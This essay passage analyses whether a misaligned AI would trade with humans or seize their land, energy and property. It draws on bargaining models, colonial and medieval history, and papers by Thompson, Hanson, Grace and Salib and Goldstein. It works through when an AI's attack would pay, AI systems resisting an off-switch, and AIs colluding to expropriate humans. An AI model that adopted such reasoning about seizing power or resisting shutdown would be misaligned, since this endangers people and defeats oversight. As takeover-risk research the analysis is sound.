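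Elephants that raid crops are in the same position. A few of them can eat a family's maize in one night, and they sometimes kill people who try to stop them. Villagers might give up a field to be rid of the danger, but an elephant can't promise to leave the other fields alone. So villagers put up fences, drive the elephants off with chilli smoke, or shoot them.

Doing damage protects a creature only if it can offer to stop. If an animal will keep doing damage whatever people do, they have a reason to get rid of it. The fighting in the north ended when Heke's men laid down their weapons, so Grey gained something by pardoning them. Humans could make an AI the same kind of offer, but the AI would have to believe that enough of them would keep their word. That might be difficult if any government, army or angry engineer could break the peace alone.

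### When an AI would rather deal than attack

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, responds to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Shulman considers an AI that is indifferent to people and might be able to defeat them, but can't be confident of it. He argues that such an AI is less motivated to fight when its chance of winning is poor. Its choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with a successful attack and with a failed one.

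If a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0, and cooperating 30, it should attack when its chance of winning is above 30%. If cooperating is worth 95, it needs a chance above 95%. Shulman therefore suggests building AI systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they get by cooperating and what they could get by force.

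*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* is much more pessimistic. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have used the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos. The energy a person needs to make 100 videos a day would let the AI make 50,000. The essay concludes that the AI would try to seize this energy even if it had one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding and the world were to last only one day, and that it would accept even worse odds if the world were to last longer.

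This is too hasty, even on the essay's own numbers. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, and a failed attack would presumably end the trade. An attack is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. That threshold is still very low, but the AI in this story has nothing else to lose. Suppose instead that it already makes 50,000 videos a day with its own energy, and that people would switch it off if it attacked and failed. Peace then gives it 50,050 videos a day, victory 100,000 and defeat none, so it needs slightly better than even odds. A longer future doesn't change that, because it multiplies all three outcomes equally.

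A large prize therefore justifies a wild gamble mainly for an AI that has little to lose. That could be a misaligned AI whose makers were about to replace it, or one with dangerous rivals. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that if several AI systems could each take over eventually, each has a reason to act before the others. One of them might attack despite a slim chance of success because it expected its chances to get worse. Humans might well defeat it, but Sotala notes that a premature attack could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

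The essay also explains why the argument rarely applies to countries. Most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and then need a long time to rebuild, and few countries are better than their neighbours at everything. The settlers in the Waikato wanted the soil, which war doesn't damage much. An AI that mainly wanted land, energy and metals would be in the settlers' position.

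Even an AI that would prefer a deal might misjudge the other side. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew its army was much better than the Russians believed. It couldn't convince them without giving away how it planned to win, and they refused to compromise. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI. Nobody can measure an AI's abilities precisely, no earlier war would show who was likely to win, and many people might be too sure that AI is harmless to think of bargaining with it.

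Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting people, just as a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an anthill. The third row of the table is already close to that case, since the weaker side could keep at most $2 out of $100.

### What humans could break, and for how long

Until machines can do all the physical work, an AI will depend on power stations, chip factories and mines that people run. In Fearon's model, this dependence is part of the AI's cost of fighting, even if nobody intends it as a threat. A war that killed the engineers would cut off the AI's electricity just as sabotage would.

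The power to resist is worth less the more patient the AI is. Suppose the AI would win with 99% probability but lose five years of output to the war. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, those five years are worth about 5% of everything it hopes to produce. Adding the 1% chance that it loses, people could demand at most 6% of the total. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delay matters less to the AI, and people could get only about 1.5%.

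But 1.5% could be plenty if the whole solar system is at stake, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Humans wouldn't need much power to get a deal that left them comfortable, as long as they made it while the AI still needed them. Keeping the deal would be much harder. Once the AI had its own robots and power stations, a war might set it back a few hours instead of five years, and it could then renegotiate.

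Humans would want lasting ways to make themselves harder to attack. Self-Aware Systems (2009), the announcement of a talk on cooperation among intelligent machines, suggests that weaker machines might survive beside stronger ones by being complicated, because posing a hard problem seems to take less effort than solving it. This relies on P ≠ NP, an unproven mathematical conjecture. Complexity might protect a secret, but not a wheat field, since an attacker can destroy the field without understanding it.

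A commitment that survives the change in power would be better. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of its new strength, and Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. An AI might also be able to rewrite its own goals so that it would want to keep its promise, which no government can do, but humans would need a way to check that it had done so. An off-switch would preserve humans' bargaining power more directly, but Goldstein expects AI systems to resist one for that reason.

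An AI could also end its dependence on human industry by offering good money for robots and power stations. Each owner who sold would keep the whole price while losing only a tiny part of humanity's shared bargaining power. For the same reason, the Māori tribes that chose a king in 1858 were trying to stop their members from selling land, but by then most of the country's land had already gone.

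## African producers and raiders: protection by withholding future output

Māori kept land where the Crown would have lost too much by taking it. Many villages in the interior of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century had little power to fight, yet they sold goods to armed traders who could have robbed them. This is probably the best historical case for thinking that humans could trade with a superintelligence they couldn't hurt.

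In *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson describes European exporters on the coast of Angola who wanted ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Middlemen went inland to get these goods in caravans of typically 70 or 80 people, bringing cloth, tobacco, gin and beads. They were also the villagers' only source of guns, and they seldom supplied any. Most villages had no defences, and a caravan that robbed one could be back near the coast before anyone caught it. The villagers couldn't punish a robber by refusing to trade with him, because he could come back and rob them again.

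### Selling what nobody has gathered yet

According to Leeson, the villagers protected themselves by keeping little that was worth stealing and by selling on credit. A caravan couldn't steal ivory or rubber that the villagers hadn't yet collected. A trader who wanted these goods had to pay first and then wait, sometimes for "months and years", as the traveller Paul Pogge put it.

The table uses invented numbers to show what each choice would be worth to a caravan.

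| | Plunder | Trade | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has a large stock ready for sale | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Village has a small stock and sells on credit | 10 | 50, after a wait | 30 |

If the village has a large stock, the caravan plunders it. If the village has a small stock and doesn't offer credit, the caravan stays away, so the village is safe but poor. Credit lets the two sides trade without leaving goods where the caravan can seize them. The caravan prefers trading on credit to staying away if its discount factor over the wait is above 30/50, or 0.6.

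The traders paid with goods like gin and tobacco, which villagers soon used up, so a caravan couldn't come back and reclaim its payment. But if the villagers didn't deliver, the caravan could still take whatever they had. Leeson argues that this threat was enough to make the villagers keep their promises.

The debt also gave the trader a reason to protect the villagers, because they had to be alive to gather the rubber they owed him. In Leeson's words, the debt turned them from targets into "productive assets". A trader waiting for ivory would also want to stop other caravans from attacking the people who owed it to him.

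This worked less well for villages whose wealth was in cattle or slaves, which they couldn't leave in the forest. If plundering such a village was worth 35 instead of 10, only caravans with a discount factor above 0.7 would choose credit, and less patient ones would attack. Leeson thinks this is why village heads demanded tribute before they allowed any trade. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.8 valued the trade at 40, so it would pay up to 5 in tribute, which in effect helped to cover the damage done by less patient caravans.

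### What the travellers' reports can show

Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers. These reports are good evidence that credit was common but weaker evidence that villagers used it to prevent robbery. Pogge gave a simpler explanation for the credit, that people had little interest in gathering goods for export unless somebody paid them in advance. The Hudson's Bay Company also gave its trappers credit, in a region where it couldn't have robbed them.

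The timing partly supports Leeson's explanation. The travellers rarely mention this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when captives were a major export, but often mention it after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836. This fits the idea that credit was a defence, because villagers could leave rubber in the forest but couldn't make themselves unavailable to raiders. But rubber and ivory take longer to collect than captives already in the village, so traders might have started paying in advance anyway.

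The reports also describe plenty of robbery. One traveller wrote that the followers of some caravans got no pay and lived by looting the country around them. Another described a trader who took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay a debt. Leeson cites an incident in which chiefs and traders from Bihe, who felt cheated in business deals, instigated attacks on three caravans. He takes it as evidence that traders punished one another for wrongdoing, but the chiefs and traders were avenging their own losses, so it doesn't show that anyone protected a village.

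Nobody counted the raids, so the reports can't show whether villages that sold on credit suffered fewer of them. Credit probably helped in some places, but we don't know how much.

Competition between caravans also mattered. Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers so little that they were barely better off than without trade. Some travellers complained that villagers asked for too much, which suggests that the villagers had other buyers. A single superintelligence would not have to compete with other buyers.

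### Rubber by force

Withholding future output works only if the stronger side can't make people produce it. In 1892, King Leopold II of Belgium gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the right to exploit the forests of two river basins in the Congo Free State, his personal colony. The companies then forced people there to produce, as Lowes and Montero describe in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*.

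Rubber in the Congo also had yet to be gathered from the forest. The companies counted the men in each village and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each every two weeks. If a man fell short, armed sentries might whip him, kill him, or hold his family until he delivered. In July 1902 one company's men imprisoned 44 chiefs around a single post. In one district, men spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest looking for rubber. By one estimate, about 10 million people, roughly half the population of the Congo, died between 1880 and 1920, many of them from hunger and disease.

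Caravans passed through a village and moved on, but the companies kept sentries there. The sentries could hold the men's families hostage in the village, so they didn't have to follow the men into the forest. So even work that nobody can supervise, like trapping beavers in winter, may give people less bargaining power than it seems. A superintelligence could presumably watch people more closely than the sentries did, and more easily.

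### A ruler's interest in what his subjects produce

Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that a robber who stays can also be better for his victims than one who moves on. A "roving bandit" takes everything, because he has no reason to leave anything for the next bandit. A "stationary bandit", who controls an area and keeps other thieves out, gets more in the long run by taking a share each year and leaving people a reason to work. Olson calls this stake in the area's output an "encompassing interest". His example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, who taxed people heavily but also fought roving bandits, and whom most of the people he taxed apparently preferred to those bandits.

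Olson's ruler will pay for roads and public order if they raise tax revenue by more than they cost. But he takes as much as he can. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed and 1 unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of 90%, they produce 10 and the ruler gets 9. At 50%, they produce 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can collect. The people keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had untaxed. He would raise the tax if people had to keep working just as hard to avoid starving.

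Recent events in eastern Congo support Olson's point about the future. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka et al., 2024) studied villages where rebels had collected taxes until the army drove them out in 2009. For the next four to five years, the rebels hid in the nearby forest and robbed the people they used to tax. In a targeted village, the yearly rate of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, rape by 18 and plundering by 10. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and don't seem to have wanted revenge. One villager explained that armed men who don't control a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

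Hiding the goods may not help much against a bandit who stays. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) found that when the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the coltan there, because the ore is too bulky to hide. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their income and collected taxes there. Even so, people were better off with a stationary bandit than without one.

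Leopold's rubber companies show the risk of relying on a ruler's long-term interest. Their contracts ran for 30 and 50 years, but they had nearly exhausted the rubber by 1905 and left the next year. This may be partly because their European agents earned more for collecting more rubber, and few could expect to still be there in 30 years. An AI might control its agents better than the companies did, but it would also need to value long-term output.

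### Thompson's four steps

The economist Henry Thompson applied Leeson's and Olson's ideas to a misaligned superintelligence in a 2025 paper, which he revised in June 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a blog post about the paper, welcomed it, though not as the final word, as a serious model of a subject that had too few serious models.

Thompson imagines that an AI needs zinc to make, say, paperclips, and that humans own the zinc. He then weakens the humans' position in four steps.

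1. Sanctions. A government can take back stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or compute. The AI trades, as long as punishing it would cost humans less than putting up with the theft.
2. Flight. The AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. If it takes too much, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only part of the zinc.
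3. Monopoly. People have nowhere to go. But if the AI takes everything, they have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI taxes them instead.
4. Credit. The AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care about future taxes. People produce only what they need for themselves until it pays in advance, as Leeson's villagers did.

The AI pays for zinc only in the first and last steps. Under flight and monopoly it never trades, because it always does better by taking a share without paying. Something other than trade then protects people from losing everything.

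For the monopoly step, let T be the tax the AI can collect in every period. If it steals instead, it gets a larger amount S at once, but only a small amount s in each later period, because people have mostly given up producing. With a discount factor of δ, the two plans are worth

taxing: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

stealing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

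T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), so the condition is

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 5. The AI then taxes people if its discount factor is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing is worth 145. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 105.

If a period is a year, 0.63 is a low threshold. Thompson expects a superintelligence to exceed it easily, because it could make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against building AI that cares only about the near future, because it might rob people if it became powerful. The warning makes sense, but some researchers have suggested this design as a way to keep AI from wanting power in the first place.

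A long lifespan doesn't guarantee patience either. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that saw a 40% chance each year of losing control to a rival would value next year's tax at only 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59 of this year's, so it would steal. Olson similarly argued that kings' subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

In the credit step, the AI pays in advance if its discount factor over the wait is at least I/E, where E is what it gains from trading and I is what it gets by ignoring people. The same condition applies to Leeson's caravans. In Thompson's model, a sufficiently patient AI pays humans their full price, which seems better for them than being taxed, although Thompson says they are worse off here than under a monopolist.

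That good result depends on the AI being able only to steal what people already have, trade with them or leave them alone. If it could also set a quota and take hostages, as the rubber companies did, people who refused to produce zinc would have no more protection than the villagers who hadn't yet collected their rubber.

### When the land is worth more than the tax

The model also assumes that the AI wants what humans make. Thompson, much like Noah Smith, defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that was better than humans at making zinc might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines.

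His formula leaves out the opportunity cost of the land and energy that humans use, but it is easy to add. Suppose clearing people away gives the AI S at once and then r in every later period, after it has paid for the machines that replace them. Clearing is worth S + δr / (1 − δ), so the AI keeps taxing people only if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − r)

With S at 100 and T at 40, the patience needed rises quickly.

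| What the AI gets per period after clearing people away (r) | Lowest discount factor at which it keeps them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once r is at least as large as T, no amount of patience protects people, because a discount factor has to be below 1. If r is larger than T, patience makes their position worse. Suppose r is 50 and clearing people away reduces the AI's initial payoff by 70, to 30. An AI with a discount factor of 0.4 would still tax them, since taxing is worth about 67 to it and clearing about 63. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would clear them away, since clearing is worth 480 to it and taxing 400. The more patient AI gives more weight to the land's future output, which outweighs the initial loss from removing people.

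Anderson and McChesney's settlers weighed buying a valley against taking it by force. Here the AI can already take what people produce, and must decide whether it wants more of that output or something else in its place. Zinc produced by people would also have to be cheaper than zinc from any other source. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* applies the same condition to selling Arnault an Oreo.

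The answer could differ from place to place. An AI could keep people at a mine they ran well but clear a city to use its land for solar panels. It could also change its decision later, because cheaper robots would raise r even if human workers were as productive as ever. Better tractors similarly made it unprofitable to keep horses that worked as well as before.

### Paying an indifferent AI to do less harm

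Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, perhaps by polluting their air. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop if making and enforcing the deal didn't cost too much. The worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay.

People may be willing to pay an AI to stop harming them but have too little to offer. Suppose an AI's factories earn it 50 a year and their smoke is killing people. The victims would give up everything they had, but if that were worth only 40 a year to the AI, it would keep the factories running. An AI that needed nothing from humans might value their offer at close to zero. It might also take the money and then threaten to pollute somewhere else.

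The proposal makes more sense when the AI can avoid the harm at little cost. If a filter on the chimneys cost the AI 1 a year, people might be able to offer it something worth 2. They could pay each year after checking that the filter was still there, giving the AI a reason to leave it on. But the AI would still have to want the payment and be unable to take it more easily by force.

### Safe from theft, but not free

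Olson objected to calling autocracies "predatory", because a settled ruler is more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf hunting elk. He was defending settled rule over anarchy. The comparison is less reassuring to people who fear that an AI would treat humans as humans treat cattle.

Thompson accepts that his argument also covers slavery. The AI would then be a rational slave-owner, and if it were patient, it would give people food, healthcare and education whenever these raised the long-run value of their work. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty.

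But much of the cruelty in the rubber concessions was meant to make men collect more rubber, and the companies profited enormously from it. An owner who found a painful punishment that raised output without damaging the workers would have no selfish reason to avoid it. He would also have little reason to educate people beyond what their jobs required, or to let them choose their work.

Such an owner would also have little reason to feed people too old or ill to work. He might feed them if that made their relatives work better, but he might also find, as the rubber companies did, that he could make the relatives work by threatening them.

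## Owners who no longer work: whether their property would still be respected

Most retired people today live on pensions, savings and rent rather than depending on a master to feed them. Younger people who could easily overpower them don't take this income and property away. If human labour lost its value, people might live in the same way, on shares in the companies that own the machines.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for something like this since the 1990s. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he imagines that you have to choose another country to retire in. You would look for people you liked, low prices and little risk of theft, rather than read a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks we should judge future robots by similar standards. Once they are vastly more capable than humans, people will have few skills to offer them, so it matters most that the robots respect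 property. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

People might not need to own much. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings could support many descendants, as long as interest rates stay high and property stays secure. If the AI economy doubled every year, $10,000 invested in it would grow to more than $10 million in ten years. He accepts that richer neighbours might outbid people for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Food could become one of those things if Barnett is right about land.

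### What would stop an AI from taking it

A stronger party could have four reasons to respect the property of people who do no work for it:

- It wants to deal with them again.
- Others are watching how it treats its partners.
- Its own property depends on the same law.
- It can't take the property alone, and the accomplices it needs are hard to bring together.

The wish for future dealings probably gives owners the least protection. Leeson's villagers could withhold the work of gathering more rubber, but a retired owner has no future work to withhold. Owners could refuse to invest again, which would matter while humans held most of the world's money and an AI needed some of it to build data centres. Once the AI could pay for its own, their refusal would have very little effect on it.

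Onlookers can protect the weak if they are willing to act together. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) describes how medieval merchant guilds did this. A ruler could rob a single foreign merchant without losing much trade. A guild could keep all the merchants from that merchant's town away, but only if it had enough control over its members to stop them from returning. Humans would need other AIs to join a similar boycott. Those AIs might join if they saw the robbery as a sign of how the robber would treat them. But they wouldn't learn much from seeing it rob someone who couldn't retaliate, just as a bank wouldn't refuse a beekeeper a loan because he takes honey from his bees.

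Hanson argues that retired owners would keep their property mainly because anyone planning to rob them would struggle to find accomplices, who would fear becoming victims themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he quotes his 1994 essay, which asks what would happen if short people killed all the tall people tonight. They would have trouble organising it, and blond people might be next. Workers could likewise rob the retired, but everyone would then worry about which group would be next.

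Retired people are also protected because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Neither is true of an AI. Grace similarly argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that because people feel for the elderly, the safety of the elderly is poor evidence of what law could do without empathy.

But she came to think that part of Hanson's argument would hold even among AIs with no such feelings. An AI that wanted to rob humans would have to seek allies among others who had committed to punishing robbers. Any of them might report it, and would risk punishment for keeping quiet. The more of them it approached, the more likely it would be caught.

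The fear of being robbed next could deter AIs from taking humans' property, but it protects humans best when they own little, and in most hopeful scenarios they start out owning nearly everything. Suppose 100 AIs own $1,000 each and all the humans together own $500. If the AIs split the humans' property, each gains $5. If an AI that is robbed later loses everything, robbing the humans pays only if it raises each AI's risk of being robbed by less than about half a percentage point. But if the humans owned $300,000, each AI would gain $3,000, and the robbery would pay unless that risk rose by more than 75 percentage points.

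The argument also holds only if there are many AIs of similar strength. Grace accepts that an AI more powerful than everyone else combined wouldn't have to worry about the law, and that three AIs which together matched everyone else could plot more easily than millions could. Companies today mostly run many copies of a few models, and copies that could predict one another might be able to act together with little need to plot.

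### The king's Jewish lenders

Grace suggests that groups most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as hated minorities, are a better test than the elderly. She thinks the law usually gives even these groups some protection, though she hadn't looked into it much. The Jews of medieval England were such a group, numbering perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 in a population of about four million.

The Church forbade Christians to charge interest. Jews could charge it when they lent to Christians, and the Crown barred them from almost any other business with Christians. The usual rate seems to have been about 43% a year. Any king was strong enough to take everything the lenders had, but for more than a century kings mostly taxed them instead. According to *Confiscation by the Ruler* (Barzel, 1992), a king who seized the loans could collect what the borrowers owed, but he couldn't lend the money out again at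 interest without breaking the Church's rule himself. The lending would end, and he would lose his income from taxing it.

As an invented example, suppose the lenders have £10,000 out on loan at 40% and need 10% to cover their costs. The king can then tax away up to the remaining 30%, or £3,000.

| | Most the king can tax each year | What he would earn each year by using the £10,000 himself |
|---|---|---|
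| The lenders have no competitors | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| Competitors push interest down to 25% | £1,500 | £2,000 |
| No competitors, but the king has a war to pay for | £3,000 | £3,500 |

The lenders keep their capital only in the top row.

The early kings did protect their source of income. In 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts. Koyama reports that Richard I was furious, partly at the loss of revenue. From 1194 his government required a written record of every loan, and officials kept these records in locked chests. This made the loans safer, but it also let the king see exactly how much he could take.

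Barzel notes that when Jewish lenders converted to Christianity, they lost the right to charge interest, and the king took their property. This fits his theory especially well, because the converts were no longer useful to the king. Hatred of their religion can't easily explain the seizures, since they had just given it up.

The protection broke down around 1240. Italian lenders had been working in England since at least 1223 and were becoming prominent. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property. He then imposed a tax of £13,333, followed by one of £40,000 in 1244. A typical levy in the 1230s had been £3,000. The Jewish community never recovered, and Edward I expelled it in 1290.

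Barzel thinks the Italians had made the Jewish lenders dispensable. He admits that the evidence is spotty, that he could not properly test two of his six predictions, and that he doesn't know why the Italians felt safe from the same treatment. Koyama puts more weight on Henry's need for cash. Parliament had refused him new taxes after 1237, he was fighting expensive wars, and the Jews were among the few people he could tax at will. Both explanations may be right, since the lower two rows of the table can apply at once.

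Historians have more often blamed the expulsion of England's Jews in 1290 on Edward I's greed or bigotry. Koyama objects that Edward didn't profit directly from the expulsion, and that bigotry can't explain its timing. But by then the Jewish lenders had little left to tax, so Edward had lost his main reason to resist other people's bigotry. Barzel himself thinks Edward gave in to it. Edward also needed the knights' consent to new taxes, and many knights had owed money to Jewish lenders.

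Retired humans would have even less protection than the lenders had, because the lenders were still doing a job. When the king ruined a lender, that lender's business stopped, but a factory would keep running if an AI cancelled someone's shares in it.

### Drawing a line around humans

The king could seize Jewish property without making his barons fear for their estates. According to a legal text of the time, whatever a Jew acquired, he acquired for the king, whereas the barons held their land under feudal agreements and had armed men of their own. Human law also separates animals from human owners, even where it lets trustees hold land for animals. For example, a farmer can tear down a beaver's dam without worrying that this weakens the title to his own house.

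Grace sees such a line as the main danger to a shared law. If the victims are clearly a separate group, each AI can expect the others to take its side without any risky conversations beforehand. It can also expect the robbery to stop with that group, so it has much less reason to fear being robbed next.

AIs could probably deny humans property rights without weakening their own, depending on the rule they chose. If owning property required a certain level of intelligence, every AI would have to worry that newer models might raise that level. A rule that excluded only biological creatures would not threaten any AI.

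Hanson and Grace would therefore try to make the line between humans and robots less sharp in advance. Hanson wants the two to live intermingled and use the same institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Grace adds that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would help. The line is very sharp in present law, because humans can own things and AI systems can't. Giving AI systems legal rights would be one way to soften it.

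A ruler who seizes one group's property sometimes seizes another's too. On 22 July 1306, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the king's orders, according to *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019). Barzel notes that at about the same time the king confiscated the property of the Templars, a Christian order that had also become a major lender. An AI that knew this history might hesitate to join in robbing humans, especially if it was rich and had few allies.

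Close ties between the groups can also backfire. In England, people of every rank owed money to Jewish lenders. When Henry's taxes forced the lenders to raise cash, they sold many of the debts cheaply to courtiers, who took the borrowers' land. This was one of the grievances behind the civil war of 1264 to 1267. Attackers massacred Jews in several towns, broke open the chests and destroyed the debt records, and the rebel leader Simon de Montfort cancelled debts to win support. Retired humans would live on rent, interest and dividends. If AIs paid these, they would all gain from a rule that ended the payments.

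A shared law might also have to last a very long time by AI standards. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future in which ordinary humans are the retired owners and "ems", computer copies of human brains, run much faster than the originals. In a debate with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance per human year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers.

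Caplan's figure is based on about a hundred generations a year. At that speed, keeping the risk below 10% over fifty human years would require a risk below about 1 in 47,000 per generation. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and a law that had already survived a thousand generations might be more likely to last than a new one, but no human legal system has lasted anywhere near that long.

### Rich families that lost their power

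Some owners have kept their wealth after losing political power. Britain's landed families once dominated Parliament, but in 1911 the House of Lords, where many of them sat, lost its power to veto most laws. Inheritance taxes also pushed many of the families into selling land, yet some are still very rich. It probably helped that no clear line separated them from the new industrial rich, who bought country estates, married into the old families and wanted their own property to be secure.

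In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humans to the aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats had minor influence at best, and in many countries they lost their position without violence. Millidge expects much the same to happen to humans in a competitive AI economy, even if they own everything at the start.

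One reason is that the most valuable kind of property changed from land to things such as factories and railways. Landowners could in principle have kept up by buying a share of everything, but much of the growth came from new firms. Some of these grew from a small loan by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. To keep up in an economy where AIs use their capital, owners would also have to charge each AI the most it was willing to pay. Otherwise the AIs would keep part of the gains and could build up wealth of their own.

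This can happen quite fast. Suppose humans own $100 trillion that grows by 10% a year, while AIs own new firms worth $1 trillion that grow by 50% a year. After 15 years the humans are four times as rich as before but own slightly less than half of the total. After 30 years they are 17 times as rich and own less than 1%. They could still live very comfortably in retirement. AIs would be less tempted to take their property, apart from their land, but the humans would also have much less influence over the law that protected them.

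LessWrong readers of the essay disputed the history. One said that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that people notice the families that kept their wealth and forget the French royals, the Qing dynasty and others who lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. Nobody had good figures on what happened to the typical aristocrat. The British families may well have been unusually lucky.

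### When all income comes from property

If people had to live on what they owned, many would have nothing to live on. In their late-2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel point out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house is of no use in making robots.

They explain why inequality hasn't grown without limit in the past. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Robots that need no human workers would stay useful however many there were, and almost all income would go to their owners.

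Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, and keep rising if the rich go on saving more and earning higher returns. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a milder version in which everyone earns the same return, so today's shares of wealth stay roughly fixed.

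Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because investors can easily build their robot factories elsewhere. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals for sharing the gains but set aside how governments would raise the money.

Several replies questioned the premises. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complained that he kept losing track of separate issues, such as how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions. The most relevant objection here comes from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he thinks it is contradictory to imagine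 that AI dominates everything while property law stays as it is.

Whether Thompson's objection holds depends on the AI's goals. An immensely powerful AI that did what its owners told it could still enforce their property rights against other people and other AIs. In that case, Trammell and Patel are right to worry about which humans own it. If the AI is misaligned, Thompson seems right, and the distribution of shares among humans would hardly matter.

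Trammell and Patel consider what might keep ordinary people powerful enough to demand a share. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope society can find a way to keep enough of this power widely shared without causing a catastrophe. That sounds dangerous even among humans. It would also do little to restrain an AI, because a virus can't infect a machine.

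Owners could also lose their property lawfully. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even if no AI seized power, a government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its army and offices would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Such a government wouldn't need a law that singled out humans. Trammell and Patel note that a land tax has advantages, because it doesn't discourage investment and owners can't move land abroad. Suppose a family lives on dividends of $20,000 a year and owns a plot that would rent to a data centre for $50,000 a year. If the government taxed all land at 60% of its rental value, the family would owe $30,000 a year and would have to sell. The tax would apply equally to every AI that owned land, so none of them would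 have to question its own title to its land. The family would get some money for the plot, but it would face the same tax wherever it moved.

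## A proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts

Hanson and Grace hope that AIs would respect human property if humans and AIs lived under the same law. But an AI system has no stake in present law, because it can't own anything and belongs to the company that made it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, in circulation since 2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes a war between humans and AI more likely. They want to give capable AI systems the rights to make enforceable contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them, all of which companies already have. They set aside whether an AI can suffer and recommend these rights purely to protect humans. A misaligned AI that could get what it wanted by trading might prefer that to fighting.

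The argument is about AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly as capable as humans, with a wide margin either way. People could switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one would have little to fear from them.

### Why each side would attack

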